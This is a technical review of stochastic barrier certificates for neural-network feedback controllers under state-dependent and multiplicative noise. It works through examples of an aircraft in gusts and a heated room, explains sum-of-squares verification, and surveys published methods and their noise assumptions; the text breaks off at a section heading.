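# State-Dependent and Multiplicative Noise in Stochastic Barrier Certificates for Neural Network Controllers

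## Neural feedback loops, barrier certificates and noise that depends on the state

A stochastic barrier certificate is a function that proves a lower bound on the probability that a randomly disturbed system stays safe for a given time. Control engineers use these functions to check the controllers of aircraft, cars and robots. The function assigns a number to every state, with low numbers where the system starts and numbers of at least 1 where it is unsafe. If random disturbances raise the number only slowly on average, the system is unlikely to reach an unsafe state soon, and a short formula converts a limit on the average rise per step into a bound on that probability. The proof consists of inequalities about a single step, so it doesn't require simulating the system or working out how its possible paths spread over time.

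More and more of these controllers are neural networks. A neural feedback loop is a physical system controlled by a neural network that reads the system's state, such as a drone whose network takes in speed and attitude and sets the thrust. Most software that computes certificates for such loops models the disturbance as random noise whose typical size is the same in every state. But the same gust of wind pushes a fast aircraft harder than a slow one. We therefore need to know what such a certificate still guarantees when the noise changes with the state, and how to build one that accounts for the change.

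### The loop and its noise

Time runs in steps. Let $x$ be the present state (a list of numbers such as positions, speeds and angles), $x'$ the state one step later, $\pi$ the neural network, so that the control input is $u = \pi(x)$, and $w$ a random disturbance that takes a fresh, independent value from the same distribution at every step. A large family of loops then has the form

$$x' = F(x, \pi(x)) + G(x, \pi(x))\,w.$$

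$F$ gives the next state without noise. The matrix $G$ converts the disturbance into a change of state, and the classes of noise differ in what $G$ depends on.

If $G$ is constant, the noise is additive: the random term has the same distribution in every state. Lavaei, Soudjani and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, a survey of the field, use a heated room as their running example. With the terms regrouped, the temperature $T$ follows

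$$T' = T + \theta\,(T_e - T) + \gamma\,\nu\,(T_h - T) + 0.6\,\varsigma,$$

where $T_e = -1$ °C is the temperature outside, $T_h = 50$ °C that of the heater, $\nu$ the heater setting, $\theta = 0.4$ and $\gamma = 0.5$ the rates of heat exchange, and $\varsigma$ a standard normal variable. The last term covers the weather and the habits of the occupants. Its standard deviation is 0.6 degrees whether the room is cold or warm and whether the heater is on or off.

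Suppose instead that the weather changes $\theta$, the rate at which the room exchanges heat with the outside, as opening a window would. The random part of $\theta$ then multiplies $T_e - T$, whose magnitude is 21 degrees when the room is at 20 °C and 6 degrees when it is at 5 °C, so the noise is 3.5 times as large in the warmer room. This noise is state-dependent, meaning that its size, direction or distribution depends on the state or the control input. It is also multiplicative, because a random factor multiplies the state or the input.

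If the heater fluctuates, the random part of $\gamma$ multiplies $\nu(T_h - T)$, so the noise vanishes when the heater is off. This noise is input-dependent. In a neural feedback loop, $u$ is a function of $x$, so input-dependent noise is also state-dependent. The separate name is still useful because training a different network changes the amount of noise as well as the loop's behaviour.

Some disturbances do not enter as an added term at all, and for them there is the more general form

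$$x' = f(x, \pi(x), w),$$

in which $w$ may appear anywhere. Sensor error is the usual case. Kistner, Neuhaus and Wildmann (2024), in *High-resolution wind speed measurements with quadcopter uncrewed aerial systems*, hovered a small quadcopter in a wind tunnel and compared the wind speed that they inferred from its motion with the readings of fixed sensors. The root-mean-square error stayed below 0.2 m/s in steady wind, reached 0.6 m/s in gusts and passed 1.3 m/s when the wind speed jumped most sharply. If a controller takes such an estimate as an input, the error goes through the network before it reaches the motors, and no matrix $G$ in front of $w$ describes the result. The general form loses nothing: as Lavaei and colleagues point out, any discrete-time system that one can describe by the distribution of its next state, given the present state and input, has an equivalent description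 of this kind with independent, identically distributed noise.

### The four conditions

A certificate needs four ingredients besides the loop: a set of initial states, a set of unsafe states, the safe set that makes up the rest, and a number of steps $N$. It consists of a function $B$ and two nonnegative numbers, the initial level $\eta$ and the per-step allowance $\beta$, such that

1. $B(x) \ge 0$ for every state $x$;
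2. $B(x) \le \eta$ for every initial state;
3. $B(x) \ge 1$ for every unsafe state;
4. $\mathbb{E}[B(f(x, \pi(x), w)) \mid x] \le B(x) + \beta$ for every safe state.

The last line is the expectation condition. The average runs over the noise $w$ alone, with $x$ held fixed. If all four conditions hold, then from any initial state

$$\Pr[\text{safe for } N \text{ steps}] \;\ge\; 1 - (\eta + \beta N).$$

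The proof uses an inequality for supermartingales, which are random processes whose expected next value never exceeds the current one. Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues (2022) state the conditions in nearly this form in *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions*. Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan (2019) gave an earlier version in *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control*, crediting the underlying bound to Harold Kushner's work on stochastic stability. They allow an extra factor that divides $B(x)$ on the right-hand side of the expectation condition, which can give better probabilities when the system tends to return towards safety. Setting that factor to 1 gives the formula above.

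With $\eta = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.0005$, for example, the loop stays safe for 100 steps with probability at least 0.94, and for 200 steps with probability at least 0.89. From step 1,980 onward the lower bound is zero or negative, so it guarantees nothing. The constant function $B = 1$ satisfies all four conditions for any system, with $\eta = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, but the resulting bound is zero. Finding a useful certificate therefore means optimising $B$ to make $\eta + \beta N$ small. A weak bound can come from a dangerous system or from a badly chosen $B$.

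Unbounded noise, such as Gaussian noise, can push the state out of any bounded region that a computer could examine. Santoyo and colleagues handle this by freezing the process when it leaves the region. Other formulations count everything outside the region as unsafe, which requires $B$ to be at least 1 there.

### What a verifier has to check

Only the expectation condition involves the network; the other three concern $B$ and the sets. The expectation condition must hold at every point of a continuous set of states, so testing sample points can't prove it. A verifier therefore divides the safe set into small regions. In each region it uses bound propagation, which passes a range of inputs through the network layer by layer and returns a guaranteed range of outputs, often as two linear functions that bound the network's output. It then checks the expectation condition for every output in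 that range, including outputs the network never produces. Where the check fails, or succeeds only with a large $\beta$, smaller regions give tighter bounds but take more computation.

Mazouz and colleagues proceed in this way with a polynomial $B$ and a single network that represents both the learned physics and the controller. Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti (2022), in *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions*, make $B$ a neural network too. No formula gives the expected output of a network under noise, so they also divide the space of noise values into cells and bound $B$ on each combination of state region and noise cell. For their vehicle model, they certified a safety probability of 87 per cent, while polynomial certificates gave 0 per cent or exceeded the available computing resources.

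State-dependent noise makes the barrier certificate harder to check because the spread of the next state's distribution, set by $G(x, \pi(x))$, varies within each region. Under additive noise, the network affects only the mean of that distribution, and the spread is known before verification starts. If $G$ depends on the input, any looseness in the bounds on $\pi(x)$ loosens the estimates of both the mean and the spread.

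That may be one reason why the additive assumption has lasted so long in this line of work. Mazouz and colleagues and Mathiesen and colleagues both assume additive noise, although the former state their four conditions for an arbitrary one-step map. *Piecewise Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025), on the design of safe feedback controllers, also assumes it. So does *StochasticBarrier.jl* (Mazouz, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026), which describes an open-source toolbox for computing certificates. Its users can enter linear, polynomial or general nonlinear dynamics, the last through piecewise linear bounds, but they specify the noise as one standard deviation per state variable, the same in every state. Seven years before the toolbox, Santoyo and colleagues had already written their discrete-time system with a state-dependent noise term $\sigma(x)\xi$. The restriction to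 additive noise comes from the numerical methods and the software, not from the definition of a certificate.

### An aircraft in gusts

A small example shows how much the restriction can cost. An aircraft flies at speed $v$ through air that is still on average, a gust $w$ adds to the airflow it meets, and drag slows it by $k(v+w)^2$. The network sets the thrust, which adds an acceleration $u$. Over a step of length $\Delta t$, with the gust constant during the step,

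$$v' = v + \Delta t\,\bigl[u - k(v+w)^2\bigr] = v + \Delta t\,\bigl[u - kv^2 - 2kvw - kw^2\bigr].$$

Expanding the square gives two random terms. In the first, $2kvw$, the gust multiplies the speed, so this noise is multiplicative and its spread grows in proportion to $v$. The second, $kw^2$, has the same distribution at every speed, so it is additive.

With $k = 0.02$ per metre, gusts from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 2 m/s, and $\Delta t = 0.5$ s, the multiplicative term changes the speed by a random amount with standard deviation $0.5 \times 2 \times 0.02 \times 2 \times v = 0.04v$. That is 0.4 m/s at a speed of 10 m/s and 1.0 m/s at 25 m/s. This value of $k$ suits a light, high-drag craft with a terminal speed of about 22 m/s when falling with its engine off. A sleeker aircraft has a smaller $k$ and therefore less noise at any given speed, but the noise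 at 25 m/s is still 2.5 times the noise at 10 m/s.

The product of gust and speed is standard in aerodynamic engineering. Under the US airworthiness rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), designers compute the load from a vertical gust with a formula that multiplies gust velocity by airspeed, so a given gust loads the wing in proportion to speed. However, this formula is a design rule for lift, not a measurement. In *Modeling and analysis of quadratic term in the wind effects on structures*, Kareem, Tognarelli and Gurley (1998) expand the wind force on a structure into the same three terms as above. For an offshore platform in a mean wind of 29.6 m/s, they compute a mean force of about 1,800 kilonewtons. The standard deviation is roughly 390 to 460 kilonewtons from the linear gust term and 30 to 42 kilonewtons from the squared term, depending on the turbulence model.

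The constant $k$ is more doubtful. In simple experiments in 1960, the wind engineer Davenport found that the drag coefficient is effectively constant for the steady part of a flow but not for the fluctuating part. A gust may therefore push somewhat more or less than the steady-flow value of $k$ implies.

Flight experiments are consistent with the formula but do not isolate the effect it describes. *NeuroBEM* (2021), which fitted a quadrotor model to flights at up to 65 km/h, reports that aerodynamic effects are insignificant at low speed but become the main source of model error at high speed or in agile manoeuvres. This error is largely repeatable, so it gives noise that grows with speed only if one chooses to treat it as noise. In *Dynamic Sensitivity to Atmospheric Turbulence of Unmanned Air Vehicles with Varying Configuration* (2010), Abdulrahim, Watkins and colleagues flew a foam aircraft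 of about half a kilogram by remote control in a large wind tunnel. At 8 m/s and 6.6 per cent turbulence (the standard deviation of the gusts relative to the mean wind), flights typically lasted about two minutes. At higher speed and 14 per cent turbulence, every attempt ended within seconds when the aircraft hit the boundaries of the tunnel. Because speed and turbulence rose together, the crashes cannot separate their effects. The linear growth in the example comes from the drag law, not from these experiments.

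### The price of a fixed noise level

Suppose an engineer measures the speed noise at 10 m/s and enters the resulting standard deviation of 0.4 m/s per step into a tool for additive noise. The aircraft is flying at 25 m/s, and the network's thrust puts the mean of its next speed 2 m/s below the speed limit. With the engineer's figure, the limit is five standard deviations above the mean, and the probability of exceeding it in the next step is about 0.0000003. The actual standard deviation at 25 m/s is 1.0 m/s, so the limit is only two standard deviations above the mean and the probability is about 0.023, nearly 80,000 times as large. (Both probabilities leave out the small $w^2$ term.) A 2.5-fold difference in standard deviation changes the probability this much because the tail of a normal distribution falls off so steeply.

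The mistake carries over into the certificate. Let the limit be 27 m/s, and suppose that from any safe speed the controller brings the mean of the next speed to 25 m/s. Let $B$ be 1 above the limit and 0 below it. Then $\eta = 0$, and the expected next value of $B$ is the probability of exceeding the limit in one step. With the fixed standard deviation of 0.4 m/s, $\beta = 0.0000003$ satisfies the expectation condition at every safe speed, and the bound for 100 steps, or 50 seconds of flight, is 0.99997. With the actual noise, the aircraft has roughly a one in ten chance of staying below the limit for those 50 seconds. All four conditions hold for the loop that the engineer entered, but the expectation condition fails for the actual loop with this $\beta$. For the actual loop, the smallest valid $\beta$ with this $B$ is about 0.032, because the standard deviation grows to 1.08 m/s at the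 limit, and the bound falls to zero after about 31 steps.

The squared term slows the aircraft by 0.04 m/s per step on average, with a standard deviation of 0.057 m/s. At 25 m/s, that standard deviation is about 6 per cent of the multiplicative term's, which matches the general rule in Kareem and colleagues that the ratio of the two equals the turbulence intensity divided by $\sqrt{2}$. They add that the squared term hardly affects the mean-square response of a structure at moderate turbulence but matters much more for the extremes. Safety limits depend on those extremes. In the aircraft example, the term changes the total standard deviation by less than 0.2 per cent, but it lowers the one-step probability of exceeding the upper limit from 0.023 to about 0.016, because the squared gust can only slow the aircraft down. Dropping the term is therefore harmless for the upper limit. For a lower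 limit, such as a stall speed 2 m/s below the next mean speed, the term raises the probability of crossing the limit to about 0.029, so dropping it is unsafe.

The example also simplifies by treating gusts at successive steps as independent. A headwind will probably still be blowing half a second later. *Onboard Wind Estimation for Small UAVs Equipped with Low-Cost Sensors* (2026) simulates a small aircraft flying at 16.8 m/s in turbulence generated by the Dryden model, which filters white noise (independent random values) so that each gust resembles the one before. Persistent gusts push the speed the same way for several steps in a row, so a bound computed for independent gusts no longer applies.

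The usual remedy is to make the gust part of the state. In the simplest version the gust follows $w' = aw + b\zeta$, where $a$ and $b$ are fixed numbers and $\zeta$ is drawn independently at each step. The pair $(v, w)$ is then a loop of the general form, and the four conditions apply to it unchanged. The noise $b\zeta$ in this larger system is additive, because the product $2kvw$ is now part of the noise-free dynamics. However, $B$ must depend on the gust as well as the speed, the verifier has one more dimension to divide into regions, and the controller may have no sensor that measures $w$. Some state dependence also remains, because the coefficients of the Dryden filters vary with airspeed, which makes $a$ and $b$ functions of $v$.

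## The case that the standard barrier condition already covers state-dependent noise

The aircraft's certificate was false because it wrongly assumed a standard deviation of 0.4 m/s at every speed. The four conditions were sound. This suggests that the standard certificate can handle state-dependent noise if the expectation condition uses the correct distribution of the next state. On this view, the theory needs no extension, and the remaining work is to compute that expectation.

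### Why the proof does not need additive noise

The method goes back to Kushner (1966), whose *Finite time stochastic stability and the analysis of tracking systems* bounded the probability that a function of the state exceeds a given level at any time before a deadline. His result covers any Markov process (a random process whose future depends on the past only through the present state), in discrete or continuous time. Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas (2007) applied a similar argument to barrier certificates in *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates*. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods* (2025) notes that they relied on Ville's inequality, which bounds the probability that a nonnegative supermartingale starting at $M_0$ ever reaches a level $\lambda$ by $M_0/\lambda$.

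The bound for $N$ steps follows in a few lines. Freeze the state at the moment it first becomes unsafe, write $x_k$ for the state after $k$ steps (frozen or not), and define

$$M_k = B(x_k) + \beta\,(N-k).$$

The second term is the unused part of the total allowance. While the state is safe, the expectation condition limits the average rise of $B$ to $\beta$ per step, and the second term falls by exactly $\beta$, so $M_k$ does not rise on average. After the freeze, $B$ stays constant and the second term keeps falling. $M_k$ is therefore a supermartingale. Both of its terms are nonnegative through step $N$, and its initial value is at most $\eta + \beta N$. If the loop becomes unsafe at some step $k \le N$, then $B(x_k) \ge 1$, so $M_k \ge 1$. By Ville's inequality with $\lambda = 1$, the probability of this is at most $\eta + \beta N$, as claimed.

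The argument uses three facts: $B$ is nonnegative, the expectation condition holds at every safe state, and the process is Markov. It doesn't use a formula for the next state, so the noise may vary in size, direction or shape from state to state, enter through a squared term as the gust does, or pass through the network as sensor error does. Gusts that persist from step to step must still be included in the state, as under additive noise.

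With $\beta = 0$ the same proof gives a bound of $1-\eta$ for all time, which is the form that Prajna and colleagues used. *Verification and Control for Finite-Time Safety of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Functions* (Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan, 2019) calls this form overly restrictive and cites Kushner's result that no supermartingale exists on a bounded set where the noise does not vanish. Gaussian noise whose size never drops below some minimum will eventually push the state out of any bounded set, so no positive safety bound can hold forever. This argument does not apply to noise that shrinks to zero at some target state. For unbounded noise, the oldest form of the certificate is therefore useful only when the noise depends on the state.

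A second proof shows where the bound loses precision. Let $V_k(x)$ be the exact probability of becoming unsafe within $k$ steps from state $x$. It equals 1 at unsafe states, $V_0$ is 0 at safe ones, and at safe states $V_k(x) = \mathbb{E}[V_{k-1}(x') \mid x]$. By induction, $V_k(x) \le B(x) + k\beta$: if the inequality holds for $k-1$, then

$$V_k(x) \le \mathbb{E}[B(x') \mid x] + (k-1)\beta \le B(x) + k\beta.$$

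Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026), in *Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles*, use this induction for certificates with a separate function $B$ for each number of remaining steps. Chen, Li and Yin (2025), in *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates*, show that the usual conditions amount to a bound on this recursion and can be unnecessarily conservative over the unsafe states. There $V_k$ is 1 but $B$ may be far above 1, which raises the average for every safe state from which the noise can reach an unsafe one. The bound is also conservative because $\beta$ has to cover the worst safe state and is added at every step, regardless of the current state. Both sources of conservatism also occur with additive noise.

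### What changes in the average

Take the loop $x' = F + Gw$, where $F$ and $G$ depend on $x$ and $\pi(x)$, and let the entries of $w$ be independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The simplest useful certificate is quadratic, $B(x) = x^{\mathsf T}Px$, with a symmetric matrix $P$ that makes $B$ nonnegative. Expanding $B(x')$ gives

$$(F+Gw)^{\mathsf T}P(F+Gw) = F^{\mathsf T}PF + 2F^{\mathsf T}PGw + w^{\mathsf T}G^{\mathsf T}PGw.$$

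The middle term averages to zero. In the last term, the average of $w_iw_j$ is 1 if $i=j$ and 0 otherwise, which leaves the sum of the diagonal entries of $G^{\mathsf T}PG$, its trace:

$$\mathbb{E}[B(x') \mid x] = F^{\mathsf T}PF + \operatorname{tr}(G^{\mathsf T}PG).$$

This is exact for any noise with the stated mean and variance, Gaussian or not. Under additive noise the trace is a single number that one computes once. Under state-dependent noise it is a function of the state and the control input, and the verifier has to carry it along when it checks the expectation condition. (Replacing the trace by its largest value over the safe set would restore the single number, at a price in precision.)

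Keeping the trace term can even give a bound that doesn't weaken with time. Suppose the state is one number, the controller shrinks it by a factor $a$ per step, and the noise has standard deviation $c\,|x|$. With $B = px^2$ and $p > 0$, the formula gives $\mathbb{E}[B(x')] = (a^2 + c^2)\,B(x)$, so the expectation condition holds with $\beta = 0$ whenever $a^2 + c^2 \le 1$. For $a = 0.9$ this allows $c$ up to about 0.43, which means the standard deviation of the noise can be 43 per cent of the state's magnitude. The same controller under additive noise of standard deviation $s$ needs $\beta = ps^2$, which is positive for any $s > 0$. Aircraft speed lies between the two cases, since the noise grows with speed but doesn't vanish at the controller's target speed.

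### Finding the certificate by sums of squares

Polynomials of higher degree usually give better bounds than quadratics, and there is a standard way to search for them. A polynomial that equals a sum of squares can't be negative; for example, $x^2 - 2x + 2 = (x-1)^2 + 1$. Sum-of-squares programming looks for such decompositions with a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation that solvers handle reliably at moderate size. To prove the expectation condition only on a safe set of the form $s(x) \ge 0$, one requires that

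$$B(x) + \beta - \mathbb{E}[B(x') \mid x] - \lambda(x)\,s(x)$$

be a sum of squares, where $\lambda$ is itself a sum of squares that the program may choose. On the safe set $\lambda s$ is nonnegative, so the remaining terms must be too.

Santoyo and colleagues compute the expectation in this expression from the moments of the noise, which are the averages of its powers. They expand $B(F + Gw)$ in powers of $w$ and replace each power $w^n$ by its average, which for a standard normal variable is 0 for odd $n$ and $1 \cdot 3 \cdots (n-1)$ for even $n$. If $F$ and $G$ are polynomials in $x$, so is the result. Whether $G$ is constant or depends on the state, the result is linear in the unknown coefficients of $B$, so the search remains convex for a fixed controller and fixed values of any extra factors. Mazouz and colleagues state the assumptions generally in their 2026 paper on obstacles. The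 dynamics are polynomial, the noise may enter anywhere, and its moment generating function has a closed formula, which gives every moment.

State-dependent noise can enlarge the semidefinite program by raising the degree of the expectation. If $B$ has degree $d$, the expectation can have degree up to $d$ times the larger of the degrees of $F$ and $G$, so state dependence does not raise this limit when $G$ has no higher degree than $F$. This holds for the aircraft when the thrust is a polynomial in the speed, because drag puts $v^2$ into $F$ while the multiplicative noise contains only $v$. A quartic $B$ then leads to degree 8 with or without the state-dependent noise. If $F$ is linear and $G$ quadratic, however, the degree doubles. The program's matrix can have one row for every monomial up to half the degree of the expectation, so with four state variables and a $B$ of degree 6, doubling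 the degree from 6 to 12 increases the matrix from 35 rows to 210.

The moment method can fail if $B$ is negative at a state the process can reach. Santoyo and colleagues require $B \ge 0$ only on a bounded region and stop the process when it leaves. In continuous time a path stops on the boundary, where $B$ is still nonnegative, but in discrete time one step can land well outside the region. A polynomial fitted to the region may be negative there, and then Ville's inequality no longer applies. Their discrete-time controller design uses linear functions $B$, and every linear function except a constant is negative somewhere. The four conditions avoid this problem by requiring $B \ge 0$ for every state, which also rules out linear certificates. This problem matters more when the noise grows with the state, because the longest jumps then start from the outer part of the region.

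With a neural network controller, $F(x, \pi(x))$ is no longer a polynomial, so the sum-of-squares test does not apply. A network of rectified linear units, which output the larger of zero and their input, is piecewise linear, often with thousands of pieces, and a network with hyperbolic tangents isn't piecewise polynomial at all. Santoyo and colleagues avoid the problem by allowing only polynomial control laws.

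One can instead treat the input $u$ as an independent variable that may lie anywhere between the linear bounds from bound propagation. If $F$ and $G$ are polynomials in $x$ and $u$, the expectation is a polynomial in both, and the test works again, region by region. Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues used such bounds under additive noise, and a polynomial $G(x,u)$ only adds terms to the expectation. The resulting proof approximates the network but not the noise.

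### The aircraft near a target speed

The aircraft shows how the calculation works out in numbers. Let the network hold the speed near 20 m/s, write $e = v - 20$ for the error, and suppose that the thrust shrinks the error by a factor of 0.9 at each half-second step. The noise has standard deviation $0.04v$ as before, so

$$e' = 0.9\,e + 0.04\,(20 + e)\,\zeta$$

with $\zeta$ standard normal. Speeds that are 8 m/s or more away from the target are unsafe, and the flight starts at 20 m/s. With $B = e^2/64$, $B$ reaches 1 exactly at the unsafe errors and $\eta = 0$. The moment formula gives

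$$\mathbb{E}[B(e')] - B(e) = \frac{0.81e^2 + 0.0016\,(20+e)^2 - e^2}{64} = \frac{0.64 + 0.064e - 0.1884e^2}{64}.$$

The smallest valid $\beta$ is 0.0101, the maximum of the right-hand side, which occurs at $e \approx 0.17$. Over 20 steps (ten seconds), the certificate proves a safety probability of at least 79.8 per cent.

If the standard deviation were fixed at 0.4 m/s, the value measured at 10 m/s, $\beta$ would be $0.16/64 = 0.0025$, and the certificate would seem to prove a 95 per cent probability of safety. This $\beta$ is about four times too small, because the noise at 20 m/s has twice the standard deviation and so four times the variance.

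The moment calculation can also include the squared gust, which the formula for $e'$ leaves out. If the thrust cancels only the drag in still air, the squared gust shifts the mean error by $-0.04$ m/s and adds 0.0032 to the variance, and $\beta$ is still 0.0101 after rounding. The bound is also easy to improve with the extra factor that Santoyo and colleagues allow in the expectation condition. When $\beta$ is small enough relative to this factor, the bound is $(1-\eta)(1-\beta)^N$. A factor of $1/0.98$ meets this requirement, leaves $\beta$ at 0.0101, and raises the certified probability to 81.6 per cent.

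Both bounds are loose, however. Under the correct noise the standard deviation of the speed settles at about 1.8 m/s, so the limits are more than four standard deviations from the target, and the real risk over ten seconds must be far below 20 per cent. The 95 per cent figure is therefore unproved by the fixed-noise calculation, but the correct calculation does not refute it. It is in fact true of this model, though that takes a different certificate. With

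$$B = 0.4\,(e/8)^4 + 0.6\,(e/8)^6$$

and the correct noise, the Gaussian moments give $\beta \approx 0.00244$ and a bound of 95.1 per cent.

That does not rescue the fixed noise level. With this better $B$ and a standard deviation of 0.4 m/s at every speed, $\beta$ comes out at about 0.00006 and the apparent bound at 99.9 per cent. The certified failure probability is now wrong by a factor of about 43, where it was wrong by a factor of 4 with the quadratic. Doubling a standard deviation multiplies the fourth moment by 16 and the sixth by 64, so a sharper certificate is more sensitive to an error in the noise. (Raising the degree has its own limits, since high moments of multiplicative noise can outgrow the controller's contraction.)

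### How much of this researchers have tested

The theorems cover state-dependent noise, but most of the published experiments do not test it. Santoyo and colleagues state their results for a noise term $\sigma(x)$ but use a constant $\sigma$ in all three of their test systems: a one-dimensional linear system, a nonlinear oscillator and a discrete-time population model. The two tests in their conference paper also have constant noise. Even with constant noise, the bounds can be loose. For the population model over two steps, with an eighth-degree $B$, the certified upper bounds on the failure probability are 0.069, 0.342 and 0.574 at three noise levels, while the simulated probabilities are 0.006, 0.051 and 0.118. The 2026 paper by Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian explicitly allows non-additive noise in its dynamics, but all six of its benchmark systems, including a car and a quadrotor, have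 Gaussian noise of fixed variance.

In *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems*, Xue, Ong and colleagues (2025) seek bounds that don't require a bounded certificate, because a non-constant polynomial is never bounded on an unbounded set of states. The first of their three examples is a random walk with additive noise, and the other two have multiplicative noise.

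The second example models two interacting populations, with a random factor multiplying one of them. The safe set is a disc of radius 2 and the horizon is 50 steps. A polynomial of degree 12 gives an upper bound of 0.8202 on the probability of staying safe, close to the 0.8141 estimated from a million simulated runs. An older condition of the same kind gives a looser upper bound of 0.9445 at the same degree. The moment method therefore handles this noise well, but a safety certificate needs a lower bound on the probability of staying safe, not an upper bound.

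The third example is a stochastic differential equation, which describes motion in continuous time by a drift (the average motion) and a diffusion (the random spread):

$$dX = -X\,dt + \tfrac{\sqrt 2}{2}\,X\,dW.$$

Here $W$ is a Wiener process, the continuous-time counterpart of a sum of independent normal steps, and the noise is proportional to the state. The system starts at $-0.8$ and should get within 0.1 of zero in 100 time units without leaving the safe set. Xue and colleagues compute lower bounds on the probability of success for two safe sets, $x < 1$ and $|x| < 10$. Their condition contains two constants that the user picks in advance, and the table shows some of their results with the first constant equal to 0.1. The function in the condition may depend on both time and the state, or on the state alone. A dash marks an entry with no value.

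| Function | Second constant | $x<1$, degree 8 | $x<1$, degree 14 | $x<1$, degree 20 | $\lvert x\rvert<10$, degree 8 | $\lvert x\rvert<10$, degree 14 | $\lvert x\rvert<10$, degree 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time and state | 0 | – | 0.7646 | 0.8033 | 0.2235 | 0.7620 | 0.8096 |
| Time and state | −0.09 | 0.3129 | 0.8244 | 0.8583 | 0.4194 | 0.8217 | 0.8672 |
| Time and state | −0.098 | 0.5355 | 0.8423 | 0.9950 | 0.9824 | 0.9865 | 0.9881 |
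| State only | 0 | 0.0000 | 0.7572 | 0.7962 | 0.1222 | 0.7555 | 0.8052 |
| State only | −0.09 | 0.1247 | 0.7937 | 0.8407 | 0.3599 | 0.8020 | 0.8616 |
| State only | −0.098 | 0.2389 | 0.8219 | 0.8503 | 0.4809 | 0.8473 | 0.8815 |

The success rate in simulation is 1. The bounds depend heavily on the polynomial degree and the hand-picked constant, and their last digits may be inaccurate. For the safe set $|x| < 10$ (third row), the bound falls from 0.9899 at degree 12 to 0.9804 at degree 18, even though a degree-18 polynomial can represent any degree-12 polynomial. Numerical error in the solver probably caused the drop.

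This example is also easy enough to check by hand, and the standard certificate does very well on it. In continuous time the expectation condition becomes a condition on the generator, the operator that gives the expected rate of change of $B$. For this system it is

$$-x\,B'(x) + \tfrac14 x^2 B''(x).$$

With $B = x^4/10^4$, the generator equals $-4B + 3B = -B$, which is never positive. $B$ is therefore a supermartingale with no allowance, and the probability of ever reaching $|x| = 10$ from $-0.8$ is at most $0.8^4/10^4$, or about 0.00004. Reaching the target in time is practically certain, because the logarithm of $|X|$ has to fall by 2.1 and falls on average by 125 over the 100 time units, with a standard deviation of 7. A polynomial of degree 4 can certify safety with probability close to 1 here because the noise vanishes at zero, where the drift takes the state.

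The four papers contain fourteen tests, two of them with state-dependent noise. One gives an upper bound on safety in discrete time, and the other gives a lower bound on reaching a target in continuous time. Neither system has a control input or a neural network. No test computes a lower bound on the safety of a discrete-time loop whose noise varies with the state, which is the case that the four conditions are supposed to cover without change. The theorem's truth does not depend on such a test, but the computation remains untested, in particular whether bounds on a real network are tight enough to leave a useful $\beta$ once the trace also varies.

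The exact method also needs a formula for $G$. For the aircraft, the drag law provides one, although its drag coefficient is uncertain for gusts. An engineer who knows only an upper bound on the noise over all safe speeds has no function to put into the trace.

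## The case for replacing the noise by a fixed worst-case law

An engineer who knows only the largest noise over all safe speeds can still use that figure at every speed. The engineer chooses one noise distribution, called a worst-case law, that is at least as spread out as the noise in any safe state, enters it into a tool as additive noise, and computes the certificate as if the noise never changed.

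A fixed worst-case law is more practical than a map of the noise over speed, attitude and thrust. The map needs measurements or a trusted formula at every point, and whoever approves the aircraft has to believe all of it. The worst-case law needs only one claim, that the covariance matrix of the noise (the table of its variances and covariances in the state variables) never exceeds a certain bound. The bound still holds under some modelling errors, such as when gusts push a little less than the steady-flow drag coefficient implies. If it also covers every input that the motors can produce, the engineer can retrain the network without measuring the noise again. Verification takes less computation too, because the spread of the next state is again a constant.

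### Tools that accept nothing else

StochasticBarrier.jl takes only zero-mean Gaussian noise with one diagonal covariance, so its users must use a fixed law and can't include even a correlation between two state variables. Mazouz and colleagues list this as a current limitation, without defending it as a cautious choice, and leave non-Gaussian and non-additive noise to future versions.

*Piecewise Stochastic Barrier Functions* (Mazouz, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2024) divides the safe set into regions and gives the certificate a constant value on each. Its theorems allow noise to enter the dynamics in any way, but the case studies that specify the noise all use additive Gaussian noise with the same covariance in every state.

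*A data-driven approach for safety quantification of non-linear stochastic systems* (Mathiesen, Romao and colleagues, 2024) drops the Gaussian assumption but keeps the noise additive. It assumes that the engineer has independent samples of the noise but doesn't know its distribution. The certificate $B$ is affine (linear plus a constant) on each region and is at most $M$ everywhere. For every sample and every safe state $x$, $B$ at the next state, plus a margin $\xi$, must be at most $B(x) + \beta$. With enough samples, there is high confidence that a fresh noise value breaks this inequality with probability at most $\varepsilon$, and the margin $\xi = M\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$ covers those rare cases. On a neural network model of a pendulum, the method certified a safety probability of 0.995, compared with 0.903 for an older sampling method. The method relies on additive noise because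 a sample taken in one state then applies in all of them. When the noise depends on the state, a gust response recorded at 10 m/s gives no direct sample of the response at 25 m/s.

The reported bound of 0.995 is inconsistent with the stated $\varepsilon = 0.005$. At the safe state where $B$ is lowest, its next value can't be lower, so $\beta$ must be at least $\xi$. Since $M \ge 1$, this alone lowers the bound by at least five percentage points over the ten steps of each test. A value of $\varepsilon = 0.0005$ would fit.

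The table sets out what the barrier methods assume.

| Source | Certificate | Noise | Position on non-additive noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazouz and colleagues, on neural network dynamics | Sum-of-squares polynomial | Gaussian, one covariance | Excluded: the proof needs constant noise moments |
| Mathiesen and colleagues, on neural barriers | Neural network | Additive, known density | Possible, with looser bounds |
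| Mazouz and colleagues, on piecewise barriers | Constant on each region | Any in theory, constant Gaussian in the stated tests | Covered by the theorems |
| Mathiesen and colleagues, on unknown noise | Affine on each region, with a ceiling | Additive, known only from samples | An open question |
| Mazouz and colleagues, on the toolbox | Polynomial, or constant on each region | Gaussian, one diagonal covariance | Left to future versions |

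None of these works argues that a larger constant covariance can safely replace varying noise. The case for the replacement therefore depends on whether one can prove that it is safe.

### When the larger noise gives a valid bound

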